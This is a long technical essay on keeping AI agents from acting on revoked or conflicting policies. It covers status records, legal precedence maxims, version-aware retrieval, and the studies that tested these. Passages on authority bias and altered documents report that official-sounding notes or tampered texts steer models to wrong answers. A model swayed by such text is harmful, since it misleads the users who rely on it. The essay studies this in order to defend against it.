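Deleting the old text also keeps it from the agent, and needs no filter that a developer might forget to apply. But whoever decides what to delete can be wrong. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a language model reads the five stored facts most similar to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each fact. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, a second model answered 98.0% of questions correctly from the results, more than with any of the three memory products in the same test. With the smaller Qwen2.5 14B, the method also deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned. The search results then contained no version of 13.3% of the facts.

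A developer can switch off a faulty filter and recover the records it hid, but can't recover a deleted record without another copy. If the shop keeps the official policy in an archive, as a retention schedule would require, deleting the copy in the agent's library amounts to withholding the policy from the agent.

### When the old text is the right text

A customer who bought a coat in March is still entitled to the 30-day return period, even if the shop marked that policy as replaced in April. Lawyers often face this situation because courts normally decide cases under the law that applied at the time. *NitiBench+* (2026) contains 1,670 questions based on Thai legal decisions from 1949 to 2026. In 71% of them, at least one cited provision has since changed or is no longer in force.

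An agent that can see only current law will answer many questions about past law wrongly while citing a genuine source. In an example from *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a user asks for France's standard corporate tax rate for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2018. The model answered 25%, today's rate, when it searched a library of current law. It gave the correct answer, 33⅓%, when its search was restricted to the version for that date.

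The remedy for both the coat and the tax rate is to filter by the date of the event, as database designers do, so that the agent receives the one version that applies. It doesn't need to see the others. Filtering out everything marked "revoked" is too crude, because a rule can be revoked for new cases and still govern old ones.

Transitional cases can require more than one version of a law. When legislators amend a law, they often put the rules for existing cases in the closing provisions of the amending act. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) examines a Korean law that determines which firms count as small or medium-sized. For decisions dated 1 April in each year from 2015 to 2026, retrieving only the statute in force on that date yielded 16% of the provisions needed, while using a fixed list of current provisions yielded 38%. Neither method yielded all the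 provisions needed in any of the twelve years.

Auditors need old text too, but they can search the archive, so their need doesn't justify showing the old policy to an agent that is handling current refunds.

A stronger reason to show old text is that the marks may be wrong. If the shop's system has mistakenly marked the 60-day policy as replaced, the agent can notice the conflict with the 30-day policy only if it receives both.

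*When Old Facts Return* measured the effect of withholding superseded text, using 130 values that had changed in software projects. A memory system that withheld replaced values answered 98.5% of questions correctly, compared with 61.5% for ordinary retrieval, which could return both old and current values. The researcher then entered each old statement a second time, as might happen if an agent reopened an old file. The memory system treated these as new changes and withheld the current values, so its accuracy fell to 10.8%, compared with 53.1% for ordinary retrieval.

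These four figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate the marks must be. If e is the share of facts for which the system withholds the wrong version, withholding gives more correct answers as long as

0.985(1 − e) + 0.108e > 0.615(1 − e) + 0.531e,

which holds until e reaches about 47%. Withholding can therefore tolerate many wrong marks and still beat showing both versions without labels, at least for the small model in that experiment. The comparison counts all errors equally, so it says little about rare errors that cause serious harm. It also doesn't include the option that citators use, which is to show the old text with a clear label.

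### What is known about labelled old text

In the study by Shen and colleagues, agents received the text of each record but not its status. The results are good evidence against showing revoked text without a label, but they don't show what an agent would do with a policy headed "Revoked on 1 April, replaced by the policy below".

Some products already provide such labels. According to Zep's documentation page *Facts*, the context block that Zep prepares for a model gives the dates between which each fact was valid. Zep also publishes sample code that adds "present" to facts with no end date. These labels depend on Zep's inferences, and the company warns that the dates do not establish that a fact is true.

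The evidence on whether labels work is mixed. *When Old Facts Return* reports a further test in which a small model, with 7 billion parameters, received either the current value alone or a sentence in the form "was A; is now B". Including the old value reduced the model's accuracy from 95.4% to 84.6% and raised the share of answers giving only the old value from 0.8% to 14.6%, even though the sentence stated plainly which value was current.

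Murshed got a better result by showing the year of each statement. In one comparison, two stores always returned the same statement first, and it was the current one for 98.9% of questions. Only one of the stores also returned older versions below it. Without dates, Qwen2.5 14B answered 32.7% of questions correctly when it saw the older versions and 98.3% when it did not. With the year beside each statement, it scored 98.3% in both cases. The newest statement was always the right one in this test, so the model only had to pick the latest year.

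*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a test closer to the shop's situation, in which six Claude and GPT models chose a company's next business experiment. The models had inherited a note that discounts were unsuitable for repeat use, but a newer record had withdrawn this restriction. In one condition, they received the old note with a line stating its archive status, followed by the newer record. They followed the newer record in 145 of 150 decisions, and in 147 of 150 when Nakayashiki repeated the test with different wording. Ten other models did so in 247 of 250.

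These models had more help than a label alone would give, because the newer record itself withdrew the restriction. Nakayashiki did not test the two texts without the status line, so the line's effect is unknown. The old record forbade the action that the situation made attractive and the new one allowed it, whereas in the study of revoked policies the old text allowed the harmful action, so a model that ignored the label there would do more damage.

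The form of a label may matter as well. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compared two ways of presenting facts that had changed. The model answered correctly 79 times out of 81 when the history was part of the prose, and 72 times out of 81 when each version was a separate dated record. Spencer attributes the difference to the old values that the separate records showed the model. An old policy that a search returns as its own passage is closer to a separate record than to history written into the prose.

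Labels, like filters, depend on somebody keeping the marks complete. Shah and colleagues found that models missed most of the replaced standards that an incomplete record listed as still in force. The models still missed many when the status line said "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, instead of "in force". Presenting the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger restored most of the lost detections for three of the four models, but also brought back false alarms.

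Until someone tests how labels affect harmful actions, the safer default is to let an agent act only on text that applies to the case at hand, and to give it a separate search for older text. If a customer produces an old receipt showing the 30-day policy, the agent can look up that policy with its dates and explain what changed. It should then run the ordinary search again before deciding on the refund. This keeps the old text available without placing it beside the current policy when the agent decides.

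### An experiment that would test labels

The experiment would use pairs of policies like those in the nine scenarios and keep the model, the question and the possible actions the same. Only the presentation of the old policy would change:

| What the agent receives | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The current policy alone | The result of withholding |
| Both policies, without labels | The harm that labels need to prevent |
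| Both policies, with "revoked" and the date on the old one | Whether a label is enough |
| The same, with a link from the old policy to its replacement | Whether the link adds anything |
| Both policies, with the label missing or on the wrong one | The harm from faulty marks |

Each scenario should run with and without a rule in the prompt, which would also show how much such a rule helps. The order of the two policies should vary, because the revoked text always came first in the original study. Some questions should concern past events, where withholding the revoked text could lead to wrong answers. The agent should also be able to ask a person instead of choosing an action.

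The experiment would need many more than nine scenarios. With mem0's filter off, agents never took the unsafe action in 42 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model. In the other 39, they took it in 341 of 390 trials (87%). A model usually makes the same choice each time it faces the same scenario, so repeating a trial adds little information.

If a model takes no unsafe action in n independent scenarios, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that labelled old text leads to unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of cases, the researchers would need about 300 independent scenarios with no unsafe actions. A 1% rate might be acceptable for an agent that handles refunds, but an agent that can delete backups would need a much lower one.

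## Which source prevails when two that are in force disagree

An agent that sees only current text can still receive two contradictory rules. A city's law may give employees seven days of paid sick leave while a company's handbook gives them five. Neither rule has replaced the other, so an end date or a "revoked" label won't show the agent which one to follow.

Lawyers have three maxims for such cases: a higher source prevails over a lower one, a later source over an earlier one, and a specific source over a general one. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) explains how these maxims apply to treaties and other international rules. The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, took up the subject because fields such as trade law and environmental law had developed separately and their rules sometimes conflicted. A company can have the same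 problem when each department writes its own policies.

### Whether the rules really conflict

The International Law Commission says two rules conflict only if both cover the facts, both bind the people concerned, and they lead to incompatible decisions. Often one rule clarifies or adds to the other, and both apply together. The Commission therefore advises interpreting rules, as far as possible, so that people can comply with all of them.

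If the handbook gives ten days of sick leave and the city's law requires at least seven, a company that gives ten complies with both. An agent that applied the maxims without first checking whether the two sources conflict would see that the law outranks the handbook and wrongly cut the employee's leave to seven days.

### What each maxim can settle

Under the maxim lawyers call *lex superior*, a higher-ranking rule prevails over a lower one, usually regardless of their dates. A constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute over a company's policy. The lower rule sometimes still applies where the two do not conflict. In international law, a treaty that conflicts with a fundamental norm, such as the ban on slavery, is void, but an obligation that conflicts with the United Nations Charter stops applying only to the extent of the conflict. The handbook's five days are like the second case,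 since the law overrides them inside the city but they still apply elsewhere.

Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, explains why legal theorists no longer regard *lex posterior*, the maxim that the later rule prevails, as a principle of logic. A legal system needs some way to settle which of two contradictory rules prevails, but it could equally well let the earlier one prevail. An agent therefore can't deduce the order of precedence from the texts, and somebody with authority has to choose it.

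Between treaties, the later one prevails automatically only if everyone who joined it had also joined the earlier one. A state that makes incompatible promises to two partners is bound to both. Likewise, if a shop promises the same shelf to one supplier in March and to another in June, the June contract doesn't cancel the March one. The Commission adds that when two treaties belong to different fields, the later date does not necessarily create any presumption. Similarly, a new security policy from the IT department might not override an older privacy policy from the legal department.

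The maxim about specificity, *lex specialis*, assumes that a narrower rule takes better account of the circumstances. If S(a) is the set of situations that rule a covers, then a is more specific than b when

S(a) ⊂ S(b),

that is, when b covers everything a covers and more. Many conflicting rules don't meet this condition. In one of Relac's examples, one rule forbids stopping a car in front of a military base and another requires stopping at red lights. A red light outside a base falls under both, but each rule also covers many situations that the other doesn't, so neither is more specific.

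Even when one law is clearly special, it may not displace all of the general law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that legislators keep statutes short by letting parts of the general law apply to the special case, sometimes with modifications. The Commission notes that a special rule doesn't normally eliminate the general one, which still governs whatever the special rule leaves out. An agent must therefore not mark the losing rule as superseded. Software that removes the older of two conflicting records makes this mistake when both are in force.

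### When the maxims point in opposite directions

A higher-ranking source normally prevails over a newer one. For example, a new statute can't override an older constitution. The choice can be less clear with court rulings. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a program that models Italian criminal law. The program's developers found pairs of contradictory rulings in which one was more recent and the other came from a higher court, and they had the program report a contradiction instead of choosing. Rank may have seemed less decisive to them because Italian judgments don't generally bind later courts the way American precedents do.

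Date and specificity conflict more often. Suppose the shop has had a rule since 2016 that customers can return shoes within 14 days, and its new policy gives 60 days for "purchases". A customer who bought boots has 60 days if the newer rule prevails, but only 14 if the more specific one does.

Canadian courts presume that a later law displaces an inconsistent earlier one. In a 2010 Supreme Court case quoted by the legal research company Alexi, a judge compares this presumption and its nested exceptions to a Russian doll. A later general law does not affect an earlier special one, unless the general law's language shows that the legislature wanted it to prevail. Similarly, according to annotations published by the Hawaii State Legislature, a later statute does not implicitly repeal an earlier one, even if it covers the same subject entirely, unless the legislature's intent is clear. On this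 approach, the shoe rule survives unless the new policy has wording such as "all goods, including shoes".

The International Law Commission says that whether specificity or date matters more "should be decided contextually". A general rule may prevail if applying the special one would frustrate the general rule's purpose or harm third parties whom the general rule protects.

Drafters can avoid conflicts by including a clause that states which rule prevails, but two such clauses can also conflict. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Century Services Inc. v. Canada (A.G.)* (2010), a tax statute protected the government's claim to unpaid sales tax "despite" any other federal law except the Bankruptcy and Insolvency Act. A statute on restructuring companies removed that kind of protection "notwithstanding" any federal law. An appeals court had sided with the tax statute. The Supreme Court acknowledged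 the apparent conflict and resolved it against the government by examining the restructuring statute's history and its role among the other insolvency laws. An agent that had retrieved only the two clauses would have had no basis for choosing between them.

### Binding, persuasive and derived sources

A source is *binding* if the person deciding must follow it even when they disagree with it. It is *persuasive* if they may follow it because its reasoning convinces them. The same text can be binding in one place and persuasive in another. For example, a state court's precedents are binding within that state and persuasive outside it. A source's rank therefore depends on the case, so it can't be stored as a single number for each document.

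Summaries and FAQs have no rank of their own because they restate other documents. Similarly, the EU's consolidated texts restate the law but are not the authentic version.

| Source | How the agent should treat it |
|---|---|
| A law that covers this person and place | Binding on the company and its staff |
| Head office policy | Binding within the company, subject to the law |
| Another branch's policy, or a regulator's non-binding guidance | Persuasive: it can help with an unclear rule but not override a clear one |
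| FAQ, summary or wiki page | A pointer to the original, which prevails if the two differ |
| The agent's record of an earlier decision | Evidence of what somebody decided once |

If the FAQ is newer than the policy, the difference may mean that the policy has changed and the library hasn't been updated. That is a reason to check with the policy's owner, but it doesn't permit the agent to follow the FAQ. De Martim, drawing on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, argues that being common in a collection doesn't make a norm valid either. A policy therefore prevails even if ten wiki pages repeat the same error about it.

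### A logic that can leave a question open

*Defeasible logic* is a formal way of reasoning with rules that stronger rules can defeat. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, extend it to laws that change over time. A program written in this logic contains facts, rules, and a *superiority relation*, a list of which rules are stronger than which. Leaving aside conclusions that are certain, the program accepts a conclusion p if

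- at least one applicable rule supports p, and
- every applicable rule that supports not-p is weaker than some applicable rule that supports p.

If two applicable rules conflict and the list ranks neither above the other, the program accepts neither p nor not-p. The equivalent outcome for an agent is "unresolved".

The ranking can depend on the date. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of the January 2007 water restrictions in South East Queensland, which let odd-numbered houses water their gardens only on Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays. The permission for those houses is stronger than the general ban on a Tuesday and weaker on a Monday. The logic also allows *defeaters*, rules that block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. A notice that head office is reviewing a policy could be a defeater, stopping the agent from relying on the policy without giving it a different rule.

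The program can only use rankings that somebody has supplied. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) discusses a standard puzzle about table manners, in which one rule forbids eating with your fingers and another requires it for asparagus. Nobody knows who made these rules or when, so they can be ranked only by specificity, not by authority or date. Many documents in a company's library also lack an issuer or a date, and an agent should not guess the missing fact.

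### A procedure, and two employees with flu

An agent could handle a conflict in the following order, starting from the original texts:

1. Confirm that each rule applies to this person, place, date and subject, and set aside any that doesn't.
2. Check whether the company can comply with all the remaining rules. If it can, there is no conflict.
3. Look for a clause that states which rule prevails, or that lets a lower source depart from a higher one.
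4. Compare rank. The higher rule prevails.
5. If the ranks are equal, compare specificity, and compare dates if both rules come from the same issuer. A rule prevails if at least one comparison favours it and none favours the other.
6. Otherwise, return "unresolved" with both rules and the reason.

A company that wants the Canadian presumption can add it to step 5, so that its older shoe rule survives a newer general policy.

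Suppose three sources cover sick leave at a company. A 2024 city law gives workers in the city at least seven paid sick days a year and forbids employers to demand a doctor's note for absences of up to three days. The company's handbook, issued by head office in January 2025, gives five paid days and requires a note "only" for absences longer than three days. In November 2026, a manager who runs one store in the city and one in the suburbs sends both stores a memo requiring a note for every sick day in December. An employee at each store then misses two days with flu.

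| Question | Store in the city | Store in the suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| How many paid sick days a year? | Seven: the law outranks the handbook | Five: the law doesn't apply |
| Does a two-day absence in December need a note? | No: the law outranks the memo | Unresolved, unless the handbook settles what managers may change |

In the city, the law overrides the memo, even though the memo is the newest and most specific source. An agent that followed the latest document would demand a note, which the law forbids. In defeasible logic, the handbook and the law both support "no note", while the memo supports "note". The law is stronger than the memo, so "no note" follows.

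In the suburbs, the manager's powers determine which source prevails. If the handbook lets managers set stricter rules for their stores, the memo prevails. If it reserves changes to head office, the handbook prevails. If it does neither, it is unclear whether the memo has any authority on this subject, and the agent should not treat the memo's date or detail as a substitute for that authority.

An agent can also go wrong at the first step. The law covers people who work in the city, so an agent that checked the employee's home address could apply the wrong rule. The search may also miss the passage that defines a rule's scope. De Martim cites an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that names religious bodies and their charities. The agent would also need the article's opening words and the items in between to tell who is barred from doing what to them.

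The word "only" in the handbook also matters because it implies that shorter absences need no note, which conflicts with the memo. Without "only", the handbook might not cover short absences, and the memo could fill the gap. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) found a similar implied rule in European data protection law. An article permits the processing of sensitive personal data "only" under certain conditions, which implies a general ban that the article never states. The system's developers relied on legal experts to write down such implied rules, and the rules for resolving conflicts, before software could apply them.

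### How models treat sources of unequal authority

Even without such a procedure, models rank sources fairly consistently. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models contradictory facts attributed to different types of source. Eleven preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. The models' rankings were also similar, with an average agreement of 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings.

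A preference for institutions would often help, for instance when a head office policy contradicts an employee's chat message. But the models also preferred popular sources, and most slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, even though none of these characteristics gives anyone the power to change a leave policy.

Models can also defer to a source merely because it sounds official. In seven of the eight models tested in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a single note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without the note. More authoritative wording had a stronger effect. The researchers also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that they could remove to reduce this deference. In four of five model families, removing it made models follow the wrong source less often,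 by tens of percentage points, with no detected loss on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a company still wants its agent to defer to the handbook, so reducing deference to every source would not be enough.

Molfetta and colleagues used 1,127 four-option questions to test models on the legal relations between EU acts, such as whether one repeals, corrects or extends another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the genuine documents. When the researchers subtly altered the documents, its score fell to 14.0%. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the altered text was steering it to wrong answers. The test is severe, because a reader without outside knowledge could not have spotted many of the changes. It still shows that a model can work out how two acts relate when the text is genuine, and that it needs a trustworthy record of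 which text is official.

Other tests concern credibility more than authority. *The SMeL Test* (2025) includes questions on which a good source and a poor one give slightly different facts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) simulates a workplace chat in which a senior figure, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party give different estimates of quantities such as customer retention. A test of authority would use rules instead of estimates and vary tone and rank separately. For example, it could pair a plainly worded city law with a confident, polished memo, then swap the styles.

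### Applying the order or only reporting the conflict

Published rules for models already set an order of precedence for instructions, but not for retrieved sources. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. A later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level. Text in files and search results has no authority by default, so a handbook that the agent retrieves is only information until someone with authority tells the agent to follow it. The developer has to set the order of precedence among sources such as a handbook, a memo and a law.

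The case for letting the agent apply that order is that most conflicts are as easy to settle as the one in the city store. If the agent reported every conflict, managers would spend their time confirming that the law outranks a memo. Fixed software can compare ranks and dates taken from records, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the model's impression of which source sounds official. The model only has to work out what each rule covers.

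The argument against an order of precedence is that it can hide a disputed legal judgment. *ContextLens* (2026) presents a system that applies the three maxims to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 6 lists the general grounds for processing personal data, and Article 9 sets special conditions for sensitive data such as health records. The system treats Article 9 as an exception that overrides Article 6, but some scholars think a company must satisfy both. The developers settled the question for every user, including those whose lawyers take the other view.

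De Martim thinks retrieval software should show recorded conflicts but not detect or settle any itself. This view still allows the maxims to be applied in a separate step after retrieval, using an approved order of precedence, as long as the output shows both conflicting rules.

An agent can apply one rule over another without declaring the losing rule invalid. Relac notes that any court may usually find that a later law has displaced an earlier one, while many legal systems let only certain courts annul a law for conflicting with a higher one. Similarly, an agent can tell the city employee that she needs no note and leave the memo in force, since it may still bind the suburban store. For cases without an answer, Relac describes a possible legal system in which a court that finds a conflict between an old law and a new one must ask the legislature to confirm the repeal. A company can adopt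 this arrangement more easily than a state can, because the agent can usually message the manager and head office.

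## What an agent should store about a source's status

An agent can apply an order of precedence only if it knows who issued each rule, for whom and for which dates. A retrieved passage rarely contains all of this, so the agent needs a separate record for each version of each rule, attached to every passage from that version. In December 2026, the shop's record for its old returns policy might look like this:

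| Field | Entry for the 30-day policy | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Returns period | The agent can't find the other versions |
| Version | March 2025, 30 days | Staff withdraw or correct the wrong text |
| Issuer and type of document | Head office, company policy | A chat message can displace the policy |
| Scope | Goods bought in any country, in shops or online | The agent applies a rule to people or goods it doesn't cover |
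| Valid period | Purchases from 1 March 2025 up to, but not including, 1 April 2026 | The customer who bought on 20 March gets the wrong answer |
| Recording time | This entry since 1 March 2026; before that, an entry with no end date | An auditor can't tell what the agent could have known |
| Changed by | Head office's notice of 1 March 2026, which replaces 30 days with 60 | A replacement looks the same as a correction |
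| Status | Revoked | A rule that nobody has checked looks current |
| Last check | 1 December 2026, in head office's policy register | An old check looks like a new one |

A rule and each version of its text need separate names because the rule continues while its text changes. De Martim (2025), in *Graph RAG for Legal Norms*, takes this distinction from library cataloguing, which separates a work from its texts. Article 6 of Brazil's constitution is one item, and each amendment to its list of social rights produces a new version of that item. Each translation is listed under the version it translates, so a new translation isn't mistaken for an amendment.

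The record contains the issuer and document type instead of a numerical rank, so that software can work out the rank for each case from the company's approved order of precedence.

The last field records where the status was checked as well as when, because some places are unreliable. For example, the US National Archives' website has an outdated copy of its instruction on routine administrative files, so someone who checked there would wrongly confirm that the instruction is current.

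### Current, revoked or unknown

In the memory systems that Shen and colleagues measured in 2026, a record that the system had assessed and found current looked the same as one it had never assessed. A missing revocation mark could therefore mean either that the policy still applied or that the system had failed to notice its revocation. Shen and colleagues' notation includes a third symbol, but it stands for a status that the store hides from the application, not for one that the system never assessed.

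Three status values would remove the ambiguity:

| Status | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked | A named act has ended the version | The 30-day returns policy |
| Current | No such act is on record, and a dated check in a named place found none | The gift-card rule, which its owner confirmed last week |
| Unknown | Neither | A travel policy from 2023 that somebody found on a shared drive |

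Software should work out a source's status when the agent asks for it, so that nobody has to update a label when the status changes. During March 2026, the 30-day policy is current with a known end date, and from 1 April it is revoked. Its valid period still determines which purchases it covers. The status shows how far the agent can rely on an open end date.

If software flags a newer rule as possibly contradicting an old one, the old rule's status should change from current to unknown, because the last check didn't cover the conflict. The old rule's valid period stays open.

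Citators use many more than three labels, but most of that detail fits better in the "changed by" field, which can record the kind of change and the part it affected. If each provision has its own record, a value such as "partly in force" is unnecessary.

Storing "unknown" is better than leaving the field blank, since a blank might also mean that a program dropped the field. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for supplying files and other data to language models, avoids a similar ambiguity by requiring servers to return an error when a requested file doesn't exist. An empty result could also mean that the file exists but has no content.

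The main objection to "unknown" is that almost every record would start with it, and people soon ignore a warning that appears on every answer. A company can quickly reduce the number of warnings by asking owners to confirm the rules that the agent uses most. People may then be tempted to clear the remaining warnings by marking everything current. Software can make this harder by rejecting "current" unless the record also gives the date and place of a check, although it can't verify that anyone did the check.

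Nor is it certain that models will treat "unknown" sensibly, since the "unverified" note that Shah and colleagues tested also brought back false alarms.

### Fixed operations for finding the right version

Recording a source's status helps only if the agent's search uses the record, and a search by similarity alone does not. An agent that writes its own database queries may leave out the date condition, and the result will look normal even if it contains the wrong version. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (De Martim, 2025, revised 2026) specifies an interface that avoids both problems by giving the agent a fixed list of operations.

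The model turns the user's question into a plan, helps identify the legal provision, and writes the answer. It can make its usual mistakes in any of these steps. Between them, the software runs operations that always give the same result for the same provision, dates and database contents.

In one of de Martim's examples, a user asks for the text of the opening clause of Article 6 of Brazil's constitution on 20 May 2001. The agent proceeds as follows:

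1. It calls `resolveItemReference` with the words "Article 6, caput of the Brazilian Constitution" (the *caput* is the opening clause). The operation returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a confidence score. The model picks one, or asks the user if none is clear.
2. It calls `getValidVersions` with the chosen item's identifier and the date 20 May 2001. This returns the version valid on that day.
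3. It calls `getVersionTextUnits`, which returns the official Portuguese text of that version.
4. The model writes the answer from that text.

The right version lists housing among the social rights but not yet food. Each version also includes the identifier of the act that produced it, so the agent can retrieve the amendment with one more call. A log of the calls lets a reviewer see which provision the model picked and which version the database returned.

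The second operation also accepts an observer date, which defaults to the present. If the agent sets an earlier date, the operation uses the database as it stood at that transaction time, as an auditor's query does.

A separate operation, `getApplicableVersions`, returns the versions that apply on a given date, rather than those formally valid on it. This distinction would help the bank whose September query about its AI Act duties returned nothing, because an agent that also requests valid versions receives the provision and the date from which it applies.

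Both operations return lists, because a statute's text and an official interpretation of it may both be valid at the same time. The interface leaves the choice between them to the agent and, when the stakes are high, to people.

The design has no benchmark results. De Martim presents it as a specification with worked examples and says its accuracy and speed still have to be compared with those of ordinary retrieval. The model can still choose the wrong law or fail to follow a cross-reference. The log would make such a mistake easier to find but would not prevent it. If an editor has missed an amendment, every operation can run correctly and still return the wrong text.

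De Martim's version record also has the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in memory systems. An empty "terminated by" field means the version is in force, so a version whose repeal nobody recorded looks the same as one that still applies. A designer could store the status and the last check in the record's free-form metadata field.

### What version labels add

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested a system that tracks versions in a graph with nodes for subject categories, documents, versions, passages and changes. For each question, a language model extracts the document and version named and decides whether the user wants the content of a version, a list of versions, or a change between versions. Questions about content go to a similarity search restricted to the named version, and the others go to the graph.

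Xu cites scores of 90% for VersionRAG and 58% for ordinary retrieval. These come from VersionRAG's first test, published in October 2025, which used 100 questions about software documentation. A graph that did not model versions scored 64%. On questions about the content of a named version, VersionRAG scored 100% and ordinary retrieval 55%. VersionRAG's advantage shrank with the small Llama 3 8B model, when it scored 55% overall and ordinary retrieval scored 47%.

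A revised edition reports larger tests with four newer models:

| Documents | Ordinary retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 869 questions | 34.3–57.6% | 84.2–94.4% |
| UK legislation | 20.7–26.0% | 67.6–74.8% |

Filtering passages by document and version achieved most of this gain without a graph. When Huwiler and colleagues switched off the graph database and used only this filter with GPT-5.4-mini, the system scored 85.5% on the software questions, compared with 86.1% for the graph without its change nodes and 94.4% for the full system. A company could therefore get much of the benefit by labelling every passage with its document and version, and adding a step that works out which version a question is about.

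The change nodes helped mainly with questions about when something changed, because often no document contains the answer. For example, the Python setting PYTHON_PRESITE was new in version 3.13. A passage from the 3.13 manual shows that the setting existed in that version, but not that it was missing from 3.12. VersionRAG compares neighbouring versions in advance and stores the differences. Without them, accuracy on such questions fell by 28.3 percentage points on average. A "changed by" field serves the same purpose for the shop, whose two returns policies may not mention each other.

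Huwiler and colleagues also removed versions from the collection to imitate an incomplete archive. With 26% of the versions left, the system could name the exact version in which a change appeared for only 19.6% of questions, but it correctly placed the change between two of the remaining versions for 85.0%. An agent can handle an incomplete record the same way. If the shop knows only that a rule ended between June and September 2024, it should store that range, because a guessed day would look as reliable as a known one.

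These results concern versions, but knowing a document's version doesn't establish when it is valid. VersionRAG can't convert a date into a version, so it could not identify which returns policy covers a purchase made on 20 March. It also assumes that each document's versions form a single sequence, whereas Python's developers maintain several releases at once, and the newest release doesn't end support for the others.

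### What existing formats can hold

A designer can take some of these fields from the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), which gives each law a permanent web address and a standard set of metadata. In *The European Legislation Identifier*, Francart, Dann and colleagues explain that ELI separates a law from its versions, as de Martim does, and includes dates and links between acts. According to the Publications Office of the EU's *European Legislation Identifier (ELI)*, publishers can supply complete sets of metadata with daily updates. One extension describes how an amendment or a court decision affects a law. Another covers draft legislation, so it could have warned the bank in June 2026 that the AI Act's deadline was about to move.

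Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to search engines, has adopted several ELI terms. Its *legislationDateOfApplicability* is separate from the date of entry into force, and Zazuko's *schema:legislationCommences* documents a link from one act to another that it brings into force. The property *legislationLegalForce* can mark a law as in force, partially in force or not in force, but it has no value for a law whose status nobody has checked.

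Akoma Ntoso, which OASIS (2018) published as a standard, is a format for the full text of laws, judgments and parliamentary debates. Instead of just storing a pair of dates for a period, it links the start and end to events in the document's history (OASIS, *Attribute interval / @start*), so an editor who closes a period has to identify the event that closed it. One group can contain several periods (OASIS, *Element temporalGroup*), which suits a rule that an authority suspended and later revived.

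The UK's official legislation website, legislation.gov.uk, shows a notice when its editors know of amendments they have not yet added to the text. This is more informative than the date of the last edit, because readers learn that the displayed wording is incomplete and can look up the amendments. A company could show a similar notice when it has approved a change to its handbook but not yet edited the text.

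These formats were designed for legal publishers. An agent is more likely to receive a company's documents through the Model Context Protocol, whose draft specification has no standard fields for a document's issuer, valid period or status. It defines three optional annotations for a file: its intended audience, its importance on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time it was last modified. The modification time changes even when somebody only corrects a typo. The importance value is meant to help a program choose what to put in the prompt, and doesn't indicate which rule has authority.

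The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, described on the protocol's blog, added a field called `ttlMs` that designers could easily mistake for a status. *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed the field, which gives the number of milliseconds for which a program may treat a result as fresh. With a value of 300,000, the program can reuse its copy for five minutes before fetching the file again. McCaffrey calls this an estimate and not a guarantee, since the file may change sooner. The field also covers only the copy's freshness. If the shop's server still holds the withdrawn 30-day policy, the agent can fetch it every five minutes and its copy will always count as fresh, even though the policy no longer applies.

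A company can add its own status fields to the protocol's results, but programs that don't recognise them will ignore them. Until there is a common standard, it is safer to apply the date condition on the server and put the version, valid period and status at the top of the text the model receives.

### What the user should see

Huwiler and colleagues recommend showing users the document and version behind every retrieved passage. For a rule that changes, the answer should also give the date the agent applied it to, and when and where someone last checked its status. The customer with the coat might read: "You have 30 days because you bought it on 20 March. The 60-day period covers purchases from 1 April. Source: head office returns policy, March 2025, checked in the policy register on 5 April." If she bought the coat in April, she can see why the answer is wrong.

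She doesn't need the recording time or the list of operations, which belong in the log. A compliance officer might need both, so the answer should link to them.

The answer should include the date of the check, because people save and forward answers. If the June answer about the bank's high-risk duties had no date, an employee who opened it in September would believe that the bank was already bound. An answer about a future date should also mention any pending change.

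When a source's status is unknown, the agent should say specifically what is unconfirmed. An employee who reads "This policy dates from 2023, and its owner has not confirmed that it still applies" knows what to ask and whom, which they wouldn't learn from a general notice that AI can make mistakes. De Martim similarly argues that a legal retrieval system should either trace a rule to the acts that give it force or acknowledge what it can't establish.

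Software should copy these details from the record into the answer. If the model writes them, it may turn "no change found on 5 April" into "this is the current policy", which claims more than the check established. When an agent issues a refund or deletes a file without first showing anyone an answer, the software should copy the same details into the log entry for that action.

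## When to check again and when to hand the case to a person

A US financial company used agents to check the identity of credit applicants. Its compliance team changed the policy so that applicants above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra round of verification. An automatic feed delivered the new document, but the agents couldn't retrieve it until a person approved it. In the meantime, the agents kept applying the old policy and put applicants through unnecessary checks. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, internal audit discovered the problem, which neither the agents nor the system's monitoring had detected.

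The paper is inconsistent about the approval step, describing it in one place as the cause of the delay and in another as the remedy the company adopted afterwards. On the first account, the agents' own records looked in order because the old policy was approved and no later approved version existed.

### Why the search returned the old policy

The paper sets out its policy search as an algorithm:

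1. Fetch every policy for this type of case and jurisdiction.
2. Keep those that a person has approved.
3. Keep those whose effective date has passed and whose expiry date has not.
4. If none remains, send the case to a person. Otherwise, take the highest version number.
5. Confirm that the text matches its stored digital fingerprint, and log the version.

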